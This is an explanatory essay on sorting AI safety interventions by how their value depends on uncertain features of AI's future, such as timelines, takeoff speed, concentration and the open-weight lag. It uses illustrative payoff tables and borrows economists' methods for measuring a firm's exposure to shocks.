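# Which AI safety interventions depend on how AI develops, and which do not

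## What it means for a safety intervention to depend on how AI develops

An AI safety intervention is any action that aims to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, such as a research programme, a law, a security measure or a training scheme. Nobody knows how AI will develop, and some interventions help only if it develops in a particular way. For example, a law that takes five years to pass will do little good if the systems its drafters were worried about arrive in two. Other interventions help whether AI develops quickly or slowly. People with technical training in government can advise ministers if those systems arrive in two years, or help write the law if they take ten.

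The European Union's AI Act gives an idea of real lead times. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date, the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024, and the last rules for high-risk systems will apply in August 2028, seven years after the proposal. The Commission asked for the technical standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026.

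A slow law can still do some good early. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and rules for general-purpose models that August, so part of the law would already have applied to a dangerous system arriving in 2026. But rules take years while AI changes in months, a mismatch that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes in *The closing window for AI governance* (2025). The first remedy it lists is deeper technical expertise throughout government.

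### The main kinds of intervention

Technical alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Safety measures inside AI companies include guarding models against theft, monitoring what the models do, and setting conditions for releasing them. Evaluation and auditing mean testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and checking whether developers keep their safety promises. Regulation puts legal duties on the companies that build or use AI.

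International agreements bind states, which need a way to check each other's compliance. This is hard to do for agreements on AI because, as CFG notes, satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what kind of model a company is training inside it. Limits on access determine who may use a model and on what terms. Strengthening society's defences protects the things AI could damage, for example by patching software or watching for new pathogens, without changing the AI itself. Training people covers degrees, fellowships and recruitment for both governments and laboratories. The categories overlap (technical expertise in government, for example, depends partly on training and partly on hiring rules and pay), but they are good enough for sorting interventions.

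### Four uncertain features of AI's future

A scenario variable is an uncertain feature of how AI will develop that could change which interventions are most valuable. Four of these variables matter for nearly everything that follows.

Timelines are how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level, and people use different levels. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, counts the years to fully automated AI research, when AI systems do all the work of building better AI systems. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), counts the years to AI that both doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad. Two people who both say "2035" may therefore be predicting different things. Estimates can also be very uncertain. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval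 runs from three years to a hundred.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In principle it is separate from timelines, since AI could reach human level late and then far surpass it within months. But Forethought expects longer timelines to bring a slower takeoff. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning of each problem before they need a solution.

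Concentration is how few companies or states control the most capable AI systems. A regulator can inspect three developers more easily than three hundred, but each of the three holds more power.

The last variable is the open-weight lag, the time between the first closed model with some ability and the first open-weight model that matches it. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company can filter requests to a closed model, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can do none of this with copies on other people's computers. If the lag is six months, limiting access to the closed model restricts the ability for roughly six months, which may not be long enough to prepare.

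### Three things that "it works in every scenario" can mean

A scenario is one combination of values of these variables. For simplicity, suppose that only timelines are uncertain, and that critical AI systems arrive in either two years or ten. A funder can spend the same sum on any one of four interventions. This payoff table gives each intervention's estimated value in each scenario, using invented scores. Zero represents what would happen without the money, and a negative score means the money made things worse.

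| Intervention | Critical systems in 2 years | Critical systems in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| A law that takes five years to pass | 0 | 10 |
| Emergency security inside AI companies | 8 | −1 |
| Technical expertise in government | 4 | 8 |
| Outside evaluation of models | 3 | 3 |

The −1 for security is based on reasoning from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) pointed out that extreme security makes life miserable for the people who work under it and slows their research. If the emergency does not come, companies may tire of the burden and abandon strict security.

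An intervention is *insensitive* if its value changes little between scenarios. Outside evaluation is a clear example, with a score of 3 in both columns. An intervention is *robust* if it is useful in every scenario considered, even if it is more useful in some than in others. Outside evaluation and government expertise are both robust. An intervention is *dominant* if it is the best choice in every scenario considered. Nothing in the table is dominant, because emergency security is best if AI comes quickly and the law is best if it comes slowly.

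Government expertise is therefore robust, but it is neither of the other two, because its value doubles from one column to the other and it comes second in both. It may still be the right thing to fund, since an intervention that isn't the best in either scenario can be the best choice when we don't know which one will occur. If the two scenarios are equally likely, expertise averages 6, compared with 5 for the law, 3.5 for emergency security and 3 for evaluation.

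Evaluation, by contrast, has the value that changes least between the two columns, but it is a poor choice because expertise scores higher in both. An online post, *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that if new forecasts keep changing what you do, your intervention may not be robust enough. That seems right as a warning against brittle plans, but always preferring the intervention whose value changes least would mean choosing evaluation even when expertise is available. An intervention can also be the best choice in both columns when its value varies widely between them. If expertise scored 9 and 20 instead of 4 and 8, its value would vary a great deal, but the funder could still ignore the forecast because the choice would be the same.

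People often conflate the three claims in practice. Clark lists actions he calls "no regret", including outside measurement of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's economic effects and more investment in securing AI developers. He thinks all of them would be very useful if powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040, but "almost certainly not" enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027. By his own account, then, his list is robust but not dominant. The label is also confusing for readers who know decision theory, where a choice's regret in a scenario is the difference between its value and the value of the best choice for that scenario. By that definition, government expertise has a regret of 4 if AI comes in two years and 2 if it comes in ten.

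Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) uses a looser test. One of its criteria is that a policy should have low costs, or clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. A policy that does slightly more harm than good in that case can pass this test without being robust.

In 2022 the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued, in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated*, that the correct actions are mostly the same whatever the timeline for AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most tasks). This is a claim of dominance, meaning that the same actions rank highest across timelines. simeon_c (2022), in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, replied that a difference of more than a couple of years does change the choice. For AGI before 2030, the post put a 70% chance on national policy having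 no strong positive effect, and so leaned towards improving the security mindset inside AI companies. This argument only requires national policy to be less useful than another option on short timelines, not useless. Brundage later changed his mind about the value of forecasts, but for a reason that has little to do with ranking interventions. He had come to think that most policymakers will not act unless the matter looks urgent.

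Whether an intervention counts as robust also depends on who scores it. Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments should hold off on heavy regulation while they hire technical talent and gather information, because both help across a wide range of futures. He admits that a libertarian may worry that a government with this capacity will use it to regulate unnecessarily. A reader who shares that worry would put a negative number in the ten-year column, at least if AI turned out to be harmless over that decade. The intervention would then no longer count as robust, even though the forecast had not changed. Bullock replies that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies too will want competent regulators. That is plausible, but it is an argument about politics that better knowledge of AI timelines would not settle.

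### Useful everywhere, urgent only sometimes

The table doesn't show when the work starts. Suppose the funder waits three years before paying for government expertise. If critical systems arrive in two years, the value falls from 4 to 0. If they arrive in ten, it falls from 8 to perhaps 7, since most of the useful years are still ahead. The intervention is useful in both scenarios, but waiting reduces its value much more if critical systems arrive early.

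Forethought argues that some work for long timelines loses value when people put it off, so it should not all wait until the work for short timelines is done. Ord's essay for Forethought gives examples of work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or rising through a large organisation. A training programme that needs eight years is no use if critical systems arrive in two. If they arrive in ten, it helps only if it starts within the next two years, so it is urgent even though there seems to be plenty of time.

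Government expertise is partly like this too. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), from the same institute as Bullock, assumes that the capacity to govern transformative AI will take years to build, and concludes that society cannot wait until the systems exist to start building it. The 4 in the two-year column is therefore a little generous, since it assumes that a government can hire at least some capable people quickly.

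### Who has to choose

A funder can support several of the interventions in the table at once, so it mostly needs to know whether its grants all depend on the same assumption. For example, five grants to different organisations do little to spread the risk if all the funded work needs ten years.

A researcher cannot divide a career among scenarios the way a funder can divide money, because one project may take three years and the choice is close to all or nothing. Forethought, in what it calls a rough note, concludes that researchers and funders should probably aim at different scenarios even if they share a forecast. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, researchers who know the field and can start at once may do the most good by preparing for short timelines, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders may do more by preparing for somewhat longer timelines, because spending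 large sums well takes time.

Governments have the slowest tools and, for now, too few people who understand the technology. In its work on managing AI risks, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the US government tries to catch up (CNAS 2025). A government that assumes a measure is enough because it is useful in every scenario may hire some experts and stop there, which is the gap Clark worried about.

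### Strategic parameters

In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review of the field, Matthijs Maas uses the term "strategic parameters" for the uncertain facts about AI's course on which the right intervention depends. He sorts them into three types. Technical parameters include timelines and takeoff speed. Deployment parameters concern who will build advanced AI and how they will use it. They cover concentration and much of the question of open weights. Governance parameters concern when and why an attempt to govern AI is likely to work. The five years that the law in the table needs are a governance parameter, and a bad enough accident might cut them to one.

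Maas writes that these parameters determine which interventions are "appropriate, necessary, viable, or beneficial". One parameter can affect these qualities differently. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares strategies across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty, and finds that the preferred strategy changes. Very short timelines might call for a worldwide moratorium on AI development, to gain time, even if alignment is only moderately hard. But they also leave states less time to negotiate a moratorium and work out how to verify it. Shorter timelines therefore make a moratorium more necessary but less viable, and a single score in a table has to combine both effects.

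Convergence Analysis, a research group, applied Maas's term in scenario planning, a family of methods for judging a strategy against several plausible futures instead of one forecast. The group expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others. It also notes that one actor may be able to change a parameter that is fixed for another. For example, a small charity cannot change the open-weight lag, but a company can shorten it by publishing its model's weights.

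## Choosing the scenario variables

Dozens of things about AI's future are uncertain, and each variable added to a payoff table multiplies the number of columns. Two variables with two values each need four columns, and ten need 1,024. A variable belongs in the table if a plausible change in it would reverse the order of two interventions under consideration. The funder can leave out the rest, however important they are in other ways.

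Timelines clearly qualify as a scenario variable. In the payoff table above, the five-year law scores lower than outside evaluation if critical systems arrive in two years (0 against 3) and higher if they arrive in ten (10 against 3). Both dates have support among serious forecasters.

Takeoff speed also passes, though this is harder to see in the table. In the ten-year column, emergency security scores −1 because the emergency never comes, and evaluation scores 3. But suppose the ten years end in a fast takeoff, inside one company and before any release. Evaluators who test released models would learn of the danger too late, while strict security might stop someone from stealing the system. Security would probably score higher than evaluation in that case. The ten-year scores therefore depend on an unstated assumption that takeoff is slow.

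The score for emergency security depends on concentration, or how many companies hold the most capable models. The 8 in the two-year column makes sense if three companies do. If thirty do, a thief can target the one with the weakest security, so securing the other twenty-nine achieves little. The score could then easily drop below the 4 for government expertise.

The open-weight lag changes which of two interventions not in the table ranks higher: giving only vetted users access to a model that is good at hacking, or paying people to patch widely used software. If the lag is two years, software companies can do much of the patching themselves before most criminals get that hacking ability, but if it is three months they can't, and money for faster patching does more good.

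Governments' willingness to act mostly affects the law. If no parliament will pass the law, its 10 becomes a 0, and it falls from first place in the ten-year column to below evaluation. If an accident cut the five years it needs to one, the law could also be worth something in the two-year column.

The number of people who use AI is not a useful scenario variable for these four interventions, because it doesn't change their ranking. A dangerous system does more damage when more people use AI, so preventing that damage is worth more, but the value rises about equally for all four. Multiplying every score in the table by 1.5 leaves the order in each column the same. The number of users might matter to a charity choosing between teaching the public to recognise AI fraud and training government staff, because the value of public teaching depends much more on it. Whether a variable matters therefore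 depends on which interventions we are comparing.

### How published scenario sets were built

Between August 2024 and April 2025, CFG built a set of scenarios for policymakers using a similar test, which it calls decision relevance. It first listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. It then cut the list to nine that were reasonably independent of one another. It dropped some parameters as "upstream" because they matter mostly through their effect on others. A global recession, for example, would act by cutting investment in AI. It dropped others as "downstream" because they mostly follow from other parameters, such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

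Each of the nine remaining parameters had a yes-or-no definition. For example, there is a "clear front-runner" if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and there are "powerful open-weight models" if anyone has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 operations. Together, the nine parameters give 512 combinations. CFG went through pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. If an American company is a year ahead of all its rivals, for instance, the United States can't also be less than a year ahead of China. CFG then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry.

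The result, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG organised them by whether automated AI research drives rapid growth in ability or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and spreads as useful but narrow tools. In Big AI, a few companies sell capable agents and gain control of the market. In Arms Race, AI research is automated and the United States and China compete with state-backed projects. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development, and the endings differ in whether controls hold. In Takeoff, automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. CFG also gave each scenario a starting growth rate for the computing power used in the largest training run: a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in Arms Race and Diplomacy, and 3.5 in Takeoff.

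CFG left out one variable that passes the test above, a "discontinuous take-off" from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. It classed this variable as upstream because such a take-off would mostly raise the chance of misalignment. That is reasonable for someone writing stories, who wants each parameter to add something new, but a funder choosing between security and evaluation still needs to know about it. The axis of fast and gradual progress doesn't cover this case, because it has no obvious place for AI that arrives late and then improves very fast.

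RAND, a policy research organisation, started instead by asking why forecasters disagree. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace most of the disagreement to three issues. The first is capability, or whether today's methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data or a new approach is needed. The second is diffusion, or how quickly AGI would transform the economy once it existed. The third is takeoff, or how AI will advance. Some forecasters expect AI to improve through many visible steps, some expect it to speed up its own development inside a laboratory, and some expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold it back for a decade or more.

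Differing definitions make the takeoff dispute worse. Sarma and colleagues contrast the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, for whom it means that the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Christiano's slow takeoff would still be the fastest economic growth in history. A planner who labels a column "slow takeoff" should therefore also specify a number of months or years.

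A factor can help explain a forecast without affecting which intervention to choose. The capability dispute affects our four interventions almost entirely through timelines. If critical systems are ten years away, the law has time to pass whether the delay comes from a lack of data or from a missing idea. Diffusion matters mainly because it affects how governments respond. If AI improves quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly, outsiders see little of the progress, and ministers have less reason to act.

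### Why the variables are not independent

Testing a plan by changing one variable and holding the rest fixed can produce an unlikely scenario, because some variables are linked. Forethought's view that longer timelines bring a slower takeoff fits the positions that RAND describes. Sarma and colleagues associate the earliest dates, in the late 2020s and early 2030s, with the belief that AI will speed up AI research and compress the takeoff, and the mid-2030s and 2040s with a gradual takeoff. AI doing AI research would cause both the early date and the fast takeoff.

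The date AGI arrives is only loosely connected to how fast it improves afterwards. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI could arrive very soon and still improve gradually. There will also be more chips in ten years than there are now, so a later AGI might have more computing power to improve itself. The invented probabilities below assume a strong but imperfect link.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Total |
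|---|---|---|---|
| Critical systems in 2 years | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Critical systems in 10 years | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The scenario with a two-year timeline and a fast takeoff has a 40% chance. Changing only the timeline gives a scenario with a 10% chance, while changing both the timeline and the takeoff speed gives the slow scenario, which also has a 40% chance.

Ignoring the link can also lead a funder to choose the wrong intervention. Suppose a treaty would take eight years to negotiate and would let states halt AI development in the middle of a fast takeoff. It is worth 10 if critical systems arrive in ten years with a fast takeoff, and nothing otherwise. That scenario has a 10% probability, so the treaty's expected value is 1. A funder who looked only at the totals and treated the variables as independent would give every cell 25% and value the treaty at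 2.5. If the alternative is worth 2 in all four cells, the funder would wrongly rank the treaty first.

China's role probably depends on timelines too. In CFG's Big AI scenario, China falls behind because it lacks hardware, and a longer timeline gives it more time to make its own chips. A ten-year scenario in which the United States has the same lead as today therefore needs an explanation. But a short timeline doesn't guarantee an American lead either. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think if an American company soon trained an AI that could replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and might get the weights.

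Concentration and the open-weight lag are linked more directly. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, no company can stay far ahead of everyone else. A scenario therefore can't combine a three-month lag with a single developer two years ahead, unless that developer is hiding its best models.

An unlikely combination can still be worth planning for. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with military planning, where governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle. A funder can keep the combination with a 10% probability on those grounds, but should give it 10% of the weight when averaging across combinations.

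### Where the variables stand in December 2026

**Timelines.** Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

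Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes around 80% of the acceleration. They conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Several simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods rely on much of the same recent data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

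Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published an opposing view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, on the same day. They also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. They think most tests of AI's ability to do AI research measure the checkable kind. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, better AI may find drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years.

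The two forecasts partly concern different events. AI could automate AI research in 2027 while hospitals and courts change slowly for another decade. The deadline for emergency security depends on when a company has a system worth stealing, so slow change in hospitals doesn't make it less urgent. Slow change in hospitals does matter for a law on AI in medicine. The forecasts directly conflict over open-ended research. The rejected papers are real evidence there, but of what agents could do when tested, while METR's estimate concerns how fast a leading company is moving with people still helping. A funder should give the two-year column a lot of weight at present, but not all of it.

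**Takeoff speed.** Nobody can observe a takeoff before it starts, so we only have forecasts of its speed. If Lifland and colleagues are right, there is a fair chance that AI goes from replacing AI researchers to outperforming nearly all experts within the same year. Their takeoff and timeline forecasts both draw on the same estimate of Anthropic's progress, so if that estimate is too high, both forecasts are probably too fast.

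**Concentration.** Three companies are at or close to the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's capabilities index in October, with Google closer than it had been since February. On public evidence, no company comes near CFG's definition of a clear front-runner. With a lower capability threshold, the number of companies grows quickly. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses a different index, the top four models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. Inspecting only the most capable systems would therefore mean visiting three companies, but it may already be too late for inspections to address abilities that appeared last spring.

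**Open-weight lag.** By the latest measurement, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a single reading can mislead by a month or two.

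The lag also depends on the ability, and it seems longer for hacking. Epoch estimates that the best open model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two other open models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. For a funder deciding whether to restrict a hacking model, these estimates are more useful than Raschka's general one. All of these estimates may understate the true lag, since companies can have stronger models that they haven't released.

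Extending the trend is risky. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin had doubts about the projection at the time. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months.

**Governments' willingness to act** is the hardest variable to measure. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer and decided against it, but that is evidence about only one measure in one country. CFG's test is much more demanding. It requires a binding agreement by at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, to restrict the development of the most capable models. No such agreement exists. Many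 possible measures fall between a national ban and a treaty of this kind, so a planner would do better to ask whether a particular government would pass a particular law.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to include too many variables. The five variables above, with two values each, give 32 scenarios, so scoring four interventions takes 128 judgements. With CFG's nine parameters, it would take 2,048. People can't make that many careful judgements, so they start copying numbers from one column to the next. The planner can merge two scenarios that rank the interventions in the same order by similar margins. If the person scoring can't explain why two neighbouring columns differ, the planner should probably drop one of the variables.

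Another mistake is to treat a decision as a forecast. Suppose a government puts the probability that it will regulate AI at 20%, gives the law a low score for that reason, and then decides not to propose it, so that the forecast causes the result it predicted. The government's own willingness to act belongs in the rows of the table, with the interventions, though other governments' willingness can stay in the columns. Similarly, when an AI company uses the table, its own security belongs in the rows, although CFG lists security as an upstream parameter. A variable is probably in the wrong place if someone using the table could settle it by making a decision.

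Readers can also mistake a vivid story for a probable one. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail how automated AI research could lead to superintelligence during 2027. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. If a story has ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. By November, they and their colleagues thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the story. Checks like these help with timelines, but they don't make the plot a forecast of specific events, such as thefts.

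Counting scenarios to estimate odds is a less obvious version of this mistake. If four out of five scenarios end badly, that doesn't make a bad outcome 80% likely, or even probable, because the writers chose which scenarios to include. CFG did not assign likelihoods to its scenarios. It also left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, explaining that misuse matters more for policy, not that such worlds are unlikely. A reader who treated its scenarios as a representative sample of possible futures would conclude that powerful open-weight models almost always lead to disaster.

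## How economists measure exposure to a shock, and what carries over

Once a funder has chosen its scenario variables, it needs to know how much each intervention's value changes when one of them changes. This is the intervention's exposure. Economists face a similar problem with firms, since a tariff or a recession reaches the whole economy but hurts some firms badly, barely affects others and helps a few. They call an unexpected change like this a shock, and they have at least five ways of estimating its effect on a particular firm. We can borrow these methods by treating the intervention as the firm and a change in a scenario variable, such as news that critical AI systems will arrive sooner, as the shock.

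### Regression on past returns

One method uses the firm's history. An economist lines up a stock's monthly returns with the economic surprises of the same months and fits an equation:

r = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + e

Here r is the return, and f₁ and f₂ are the surprises, for example in industrial output and inflation. Each b is an exposure, a is the return in a month without surprises, and e is the part of the return that the factors don't explain, such as the effect of a fire at the firm's main factory. Suppose b₁ is 2 and b₂ is −0.5. If output growth is one point higher than expected and inflation two points higher, the predicted return is a + 2 − 1, or one point above a. The factors have to be surprises because the share price already reflects what investors expected.

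In *Economic Forces and the Stock Market*, Chen, Roll and Ross (1986) measured stocks' exposure to five factors: growth in industrial production, unexpected inflation, changes in expected inflation, the gap in returns between risky corporate bonds and government bonds, and the gap in returns between long-term and short-term government bonds. They used data from 1953 to 1983, grouped stocks into 20 portfolios by firm size, and estimated each portfolio's exposures from the previous five years of monthly returns. They then checked whether the more exposed portfolios earned different returns over the next twelve months, and repeated this for each year. Portfolios more exposed to industrial production earned higher returns, with a t-statistic of about 3.6. Researchers usually treat anything above 2 as unlikely to be chance.

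Even with good data, the exposures were hard to estimate precisely. When Chen and colleagues estimated them for each portfolio, the largest t-statistic for any of the economic factors was 3.4, and most were much smaller. The inflation factors mattered only between 1968 and 1977. When the researchers grouped stocks by share price instead of firm size, the factors were only marginally significant.

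To do the same for technical expertise in government, someone would need to know its value every month, but it has no market price. Donations are a poor substitute, since many donors decide once a year and lose nothing if they judge badly. Surprises are easier to measure because forecasters publish revised timelines, but the record is short. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a monthly record since then has about 48 entries, while Chen and colleagues used 60 to estimate a single set of exposures. Critical systems did not arrive in any of those 48 months, so the record can't show what an intervention is worth when they do.

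The equation also assumes that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect. The five-year law in the payoff table is worth 0 if critical systems arrive in two years and 10 if they arrive in ten. A straight line between those values rises by 1.25 points a year, which would make the law worth 2.5 if the systems arrive in four years. But the law would not have passed by then, so its true value would still be about 0.

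### Event studies

In an event study, an economist examines stock prices in the days around a single event. For each firm, the economist subtracts the return predicted from the whole market's movement from the actual return. If the event was a surprise and nothing else important happened that week, the difference is investors' estimate of how much the event changed the firm's value. This method requires daily prices and an exact date, but not a long record of similar events.

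To study the release of ChatGPT, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues ranked American listed companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could speed up, and split them into five groups (*Generative AI and Firm Values*, 2024). Over the 11 trading days from 30 November to 14 December 2022, shares in the most exposed group outperformed those in the least exposed by 0.44 percentage points a day, or almost 5% in total. The gap remained when they compared firms within the same industry and when they excluded the technology sector, so investors were probably not just buying companies that sell AI.

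The ranking alone could not show whether exposure raised or lowered a firm's value. Having employees whose work AI can do might raise it, because the firm can cut costs, or lower it, because new competitors can do the same work cheaply. Share prices showed which effect investors expected to be larger. Safety interventions have no comparable market price, so someone has to argue for the direction of each effect.

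The nearest substitute for a market is a panel of experts who score the same interventions every month and again just after a surprise. The organiser could subtract the average change across all the interventions, as economists subtract the market's movement. Otherwise, if the panel became more alarmed about AI and raised every score, every intervention would look exposed. Anyone could set up such a panel, but they would have to do so before the surprise.

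AI news also comes too fast to cleanly isolate a panel's reaction to one event. The AI Futures Project's shorter timelines and Kapoor and colleagues' case for slower change came out on the same day, so a panel that changed its scores that week could have been reacting to either one. And panel members don't lose money when they are wrong. I expect their scores to be useful for spotting mistakes in another estimate but too weak to rely on alone.

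### Counting words in earnings calls

Most American listed companies hold a conference call each quarter to discuss their results and answer analysts' questions. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019), in *Firm-Level Political Risk*, collected transcripts of 178,173 of these calls from 7,357 firms. They used a program to find two-word phrases typical of politics by comparing political texts, including a textbook on American politics, with non-political ones, including an accounting textbook. For each call, they counted how often these phrases came up together with "risk", "uncertainty" or a synonym, and divided the count by the length of the call.

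The period and the firm's sector explained only about 8% of the variation in the scores. The other 92% was at the firm level, mostly from changes over time in which firms within a sector faced the risk. Some of this firm-level variation is probably measurement error, as Hassan and colleagues acknowledge, but the scores did predict behaviour. When a firm's score for a political topic rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it would lobby on that topic in the next quarter rose by 11% relative to the average. If safety work is at all similar, we may not learn much about a project's exposure from knowing that it is "regulation" or "training".

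The method also works for shocks with little history. In *Firm-Level Exposure to Epidemic Diseases* (2023), Hassan, Hollander and colleagues measured the share of each call that concerned Covid-19 or an earlier epidemic, using 333,626 transcripts from 12,952 firms in 82 countries. In the second and third quarters of 2020, about 3% of all sentences mentioned Covid-19. They could also separate worries about supply from worries about demand, a distinction that share prices don't show. They circulated their first draft in March 2020, the month the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

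AI safety organisations don't hold earnings calls, but their grant applications could be used in the same way. A large funder has hundreds of applications in roughly the same format, and could count how often applicants make their plans conditional on timelines or on access to closed models. But the count would measure how much applicants talk about these things, rather than how much their plans depend on them. An applicant who knows that the funder worries about short timelines will mention them often. Another may propose an eight-year training programme without mentioning timelines at all, and would score zero.

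Analysts can press managers on subjects the managers would rather avoid, and a funder could do the same by asking every grantee each quarter, "What would you do differently if critical systems were two years away?" A grantee with no answer may have a robust project, or may not have thought about the question. The funder would have to read the answers to find out which, and this is feasible for a few hundred grants.

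### Adding up a firm's inputs

Economists can also estimate exposure from what a firm is made of, before anyone sees how it reacts. They multiply each input's share by the shock to that input and add the results:

exposure = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ + …

Suppose a firm buys 60% of its imports from a country whose tariff rises by 30 percentage points and 40% from one whose tariff rises by 10. Its exposure is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10, or 22 points.

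The Atlanta Fed's *Are US Importers Ready for New Tariff Landscape* (2025) does this calculation for American importers. It takes the rise in the tariff on each product category from each country between 2024 and 2025, and weights it by the share of the firm's imports that came from that category and country. The average importer faced a rise of 25 percentage points, but firms fell into two groups, one with rises of 10 to 20 points and another with rises of 25 to 35. Small firms were more likely to be in the second group.

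Different people can estimate the shares and the shock at different times. Equitable Growth's *Tariffs impact U.S. industries differently, with manufacturing the most exposed* measures an industry's exposure to tariffs by the share of its inputs that are imported, before considering any particular tariff. A funder can likewise list an intervention's dependencies this year and apply new forecasts to the same list next year.

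For an intervention, the inputs might be time, staff, access to models, or a government willing to act, but it is often easier to list the ways the intervention does good. In the payoff table, government expertise scores 8 if critical systems arrive in ten years. Suppose that 3 of those points come from advising ministers and 5 from helping to write laws. If the systems arrive in two years instead, the advice keeps its full value, but the legal work loses 80% of its value because few laws pass in time. The total loss is 3/8 × 0% + 5/8 × 80%, or 50%, so the score falls from 8 to 4. These numbers are still guesses, but a critic can now dispute the 80% without disputing the whole score.

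Eisfeldt and colleagues used the same approach on a large scale for the ranking in their event study. They had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, judge whether generative AI could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 work tasks. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT alone could do this, 0.5 if it would take additional software, and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged the scores within each of 923 occupations, then weighted the occupations by their share of each firm's employees. Across 2,518 firms, the average exposure was 35%. The model's judgements were more consistent from run to run than human judges' were with one another. A funder could use a much better model to break down hundreds of projects in this way, though its judgements could be consistent and still wrong.

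#### When adding up goes wrong

Tariff costs can be added together, but the inputs to an intervention may not combine that way. The five-year law needs both enough time and a willing parliament. If each gets a weight of one half, the formula implies that a law with plenty of time but no support keeps half its value, when it has none. For inputs that an intervention can't do without, the planner should instead multiply together the fraction of each that remains, which gives zero when there is no support.

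Eisfeldt and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Some of a job's tasks are central to it and others are supplementary, but a simple average gives them equal weight. When a firm's exposure came entirely from central tasks, the effects on its hiring and profits were more than twice as large as the average effects. So if a change in timelines affects only a small part of a project, how much it matters depends partly on whether the rest of the project would be useful without that part.

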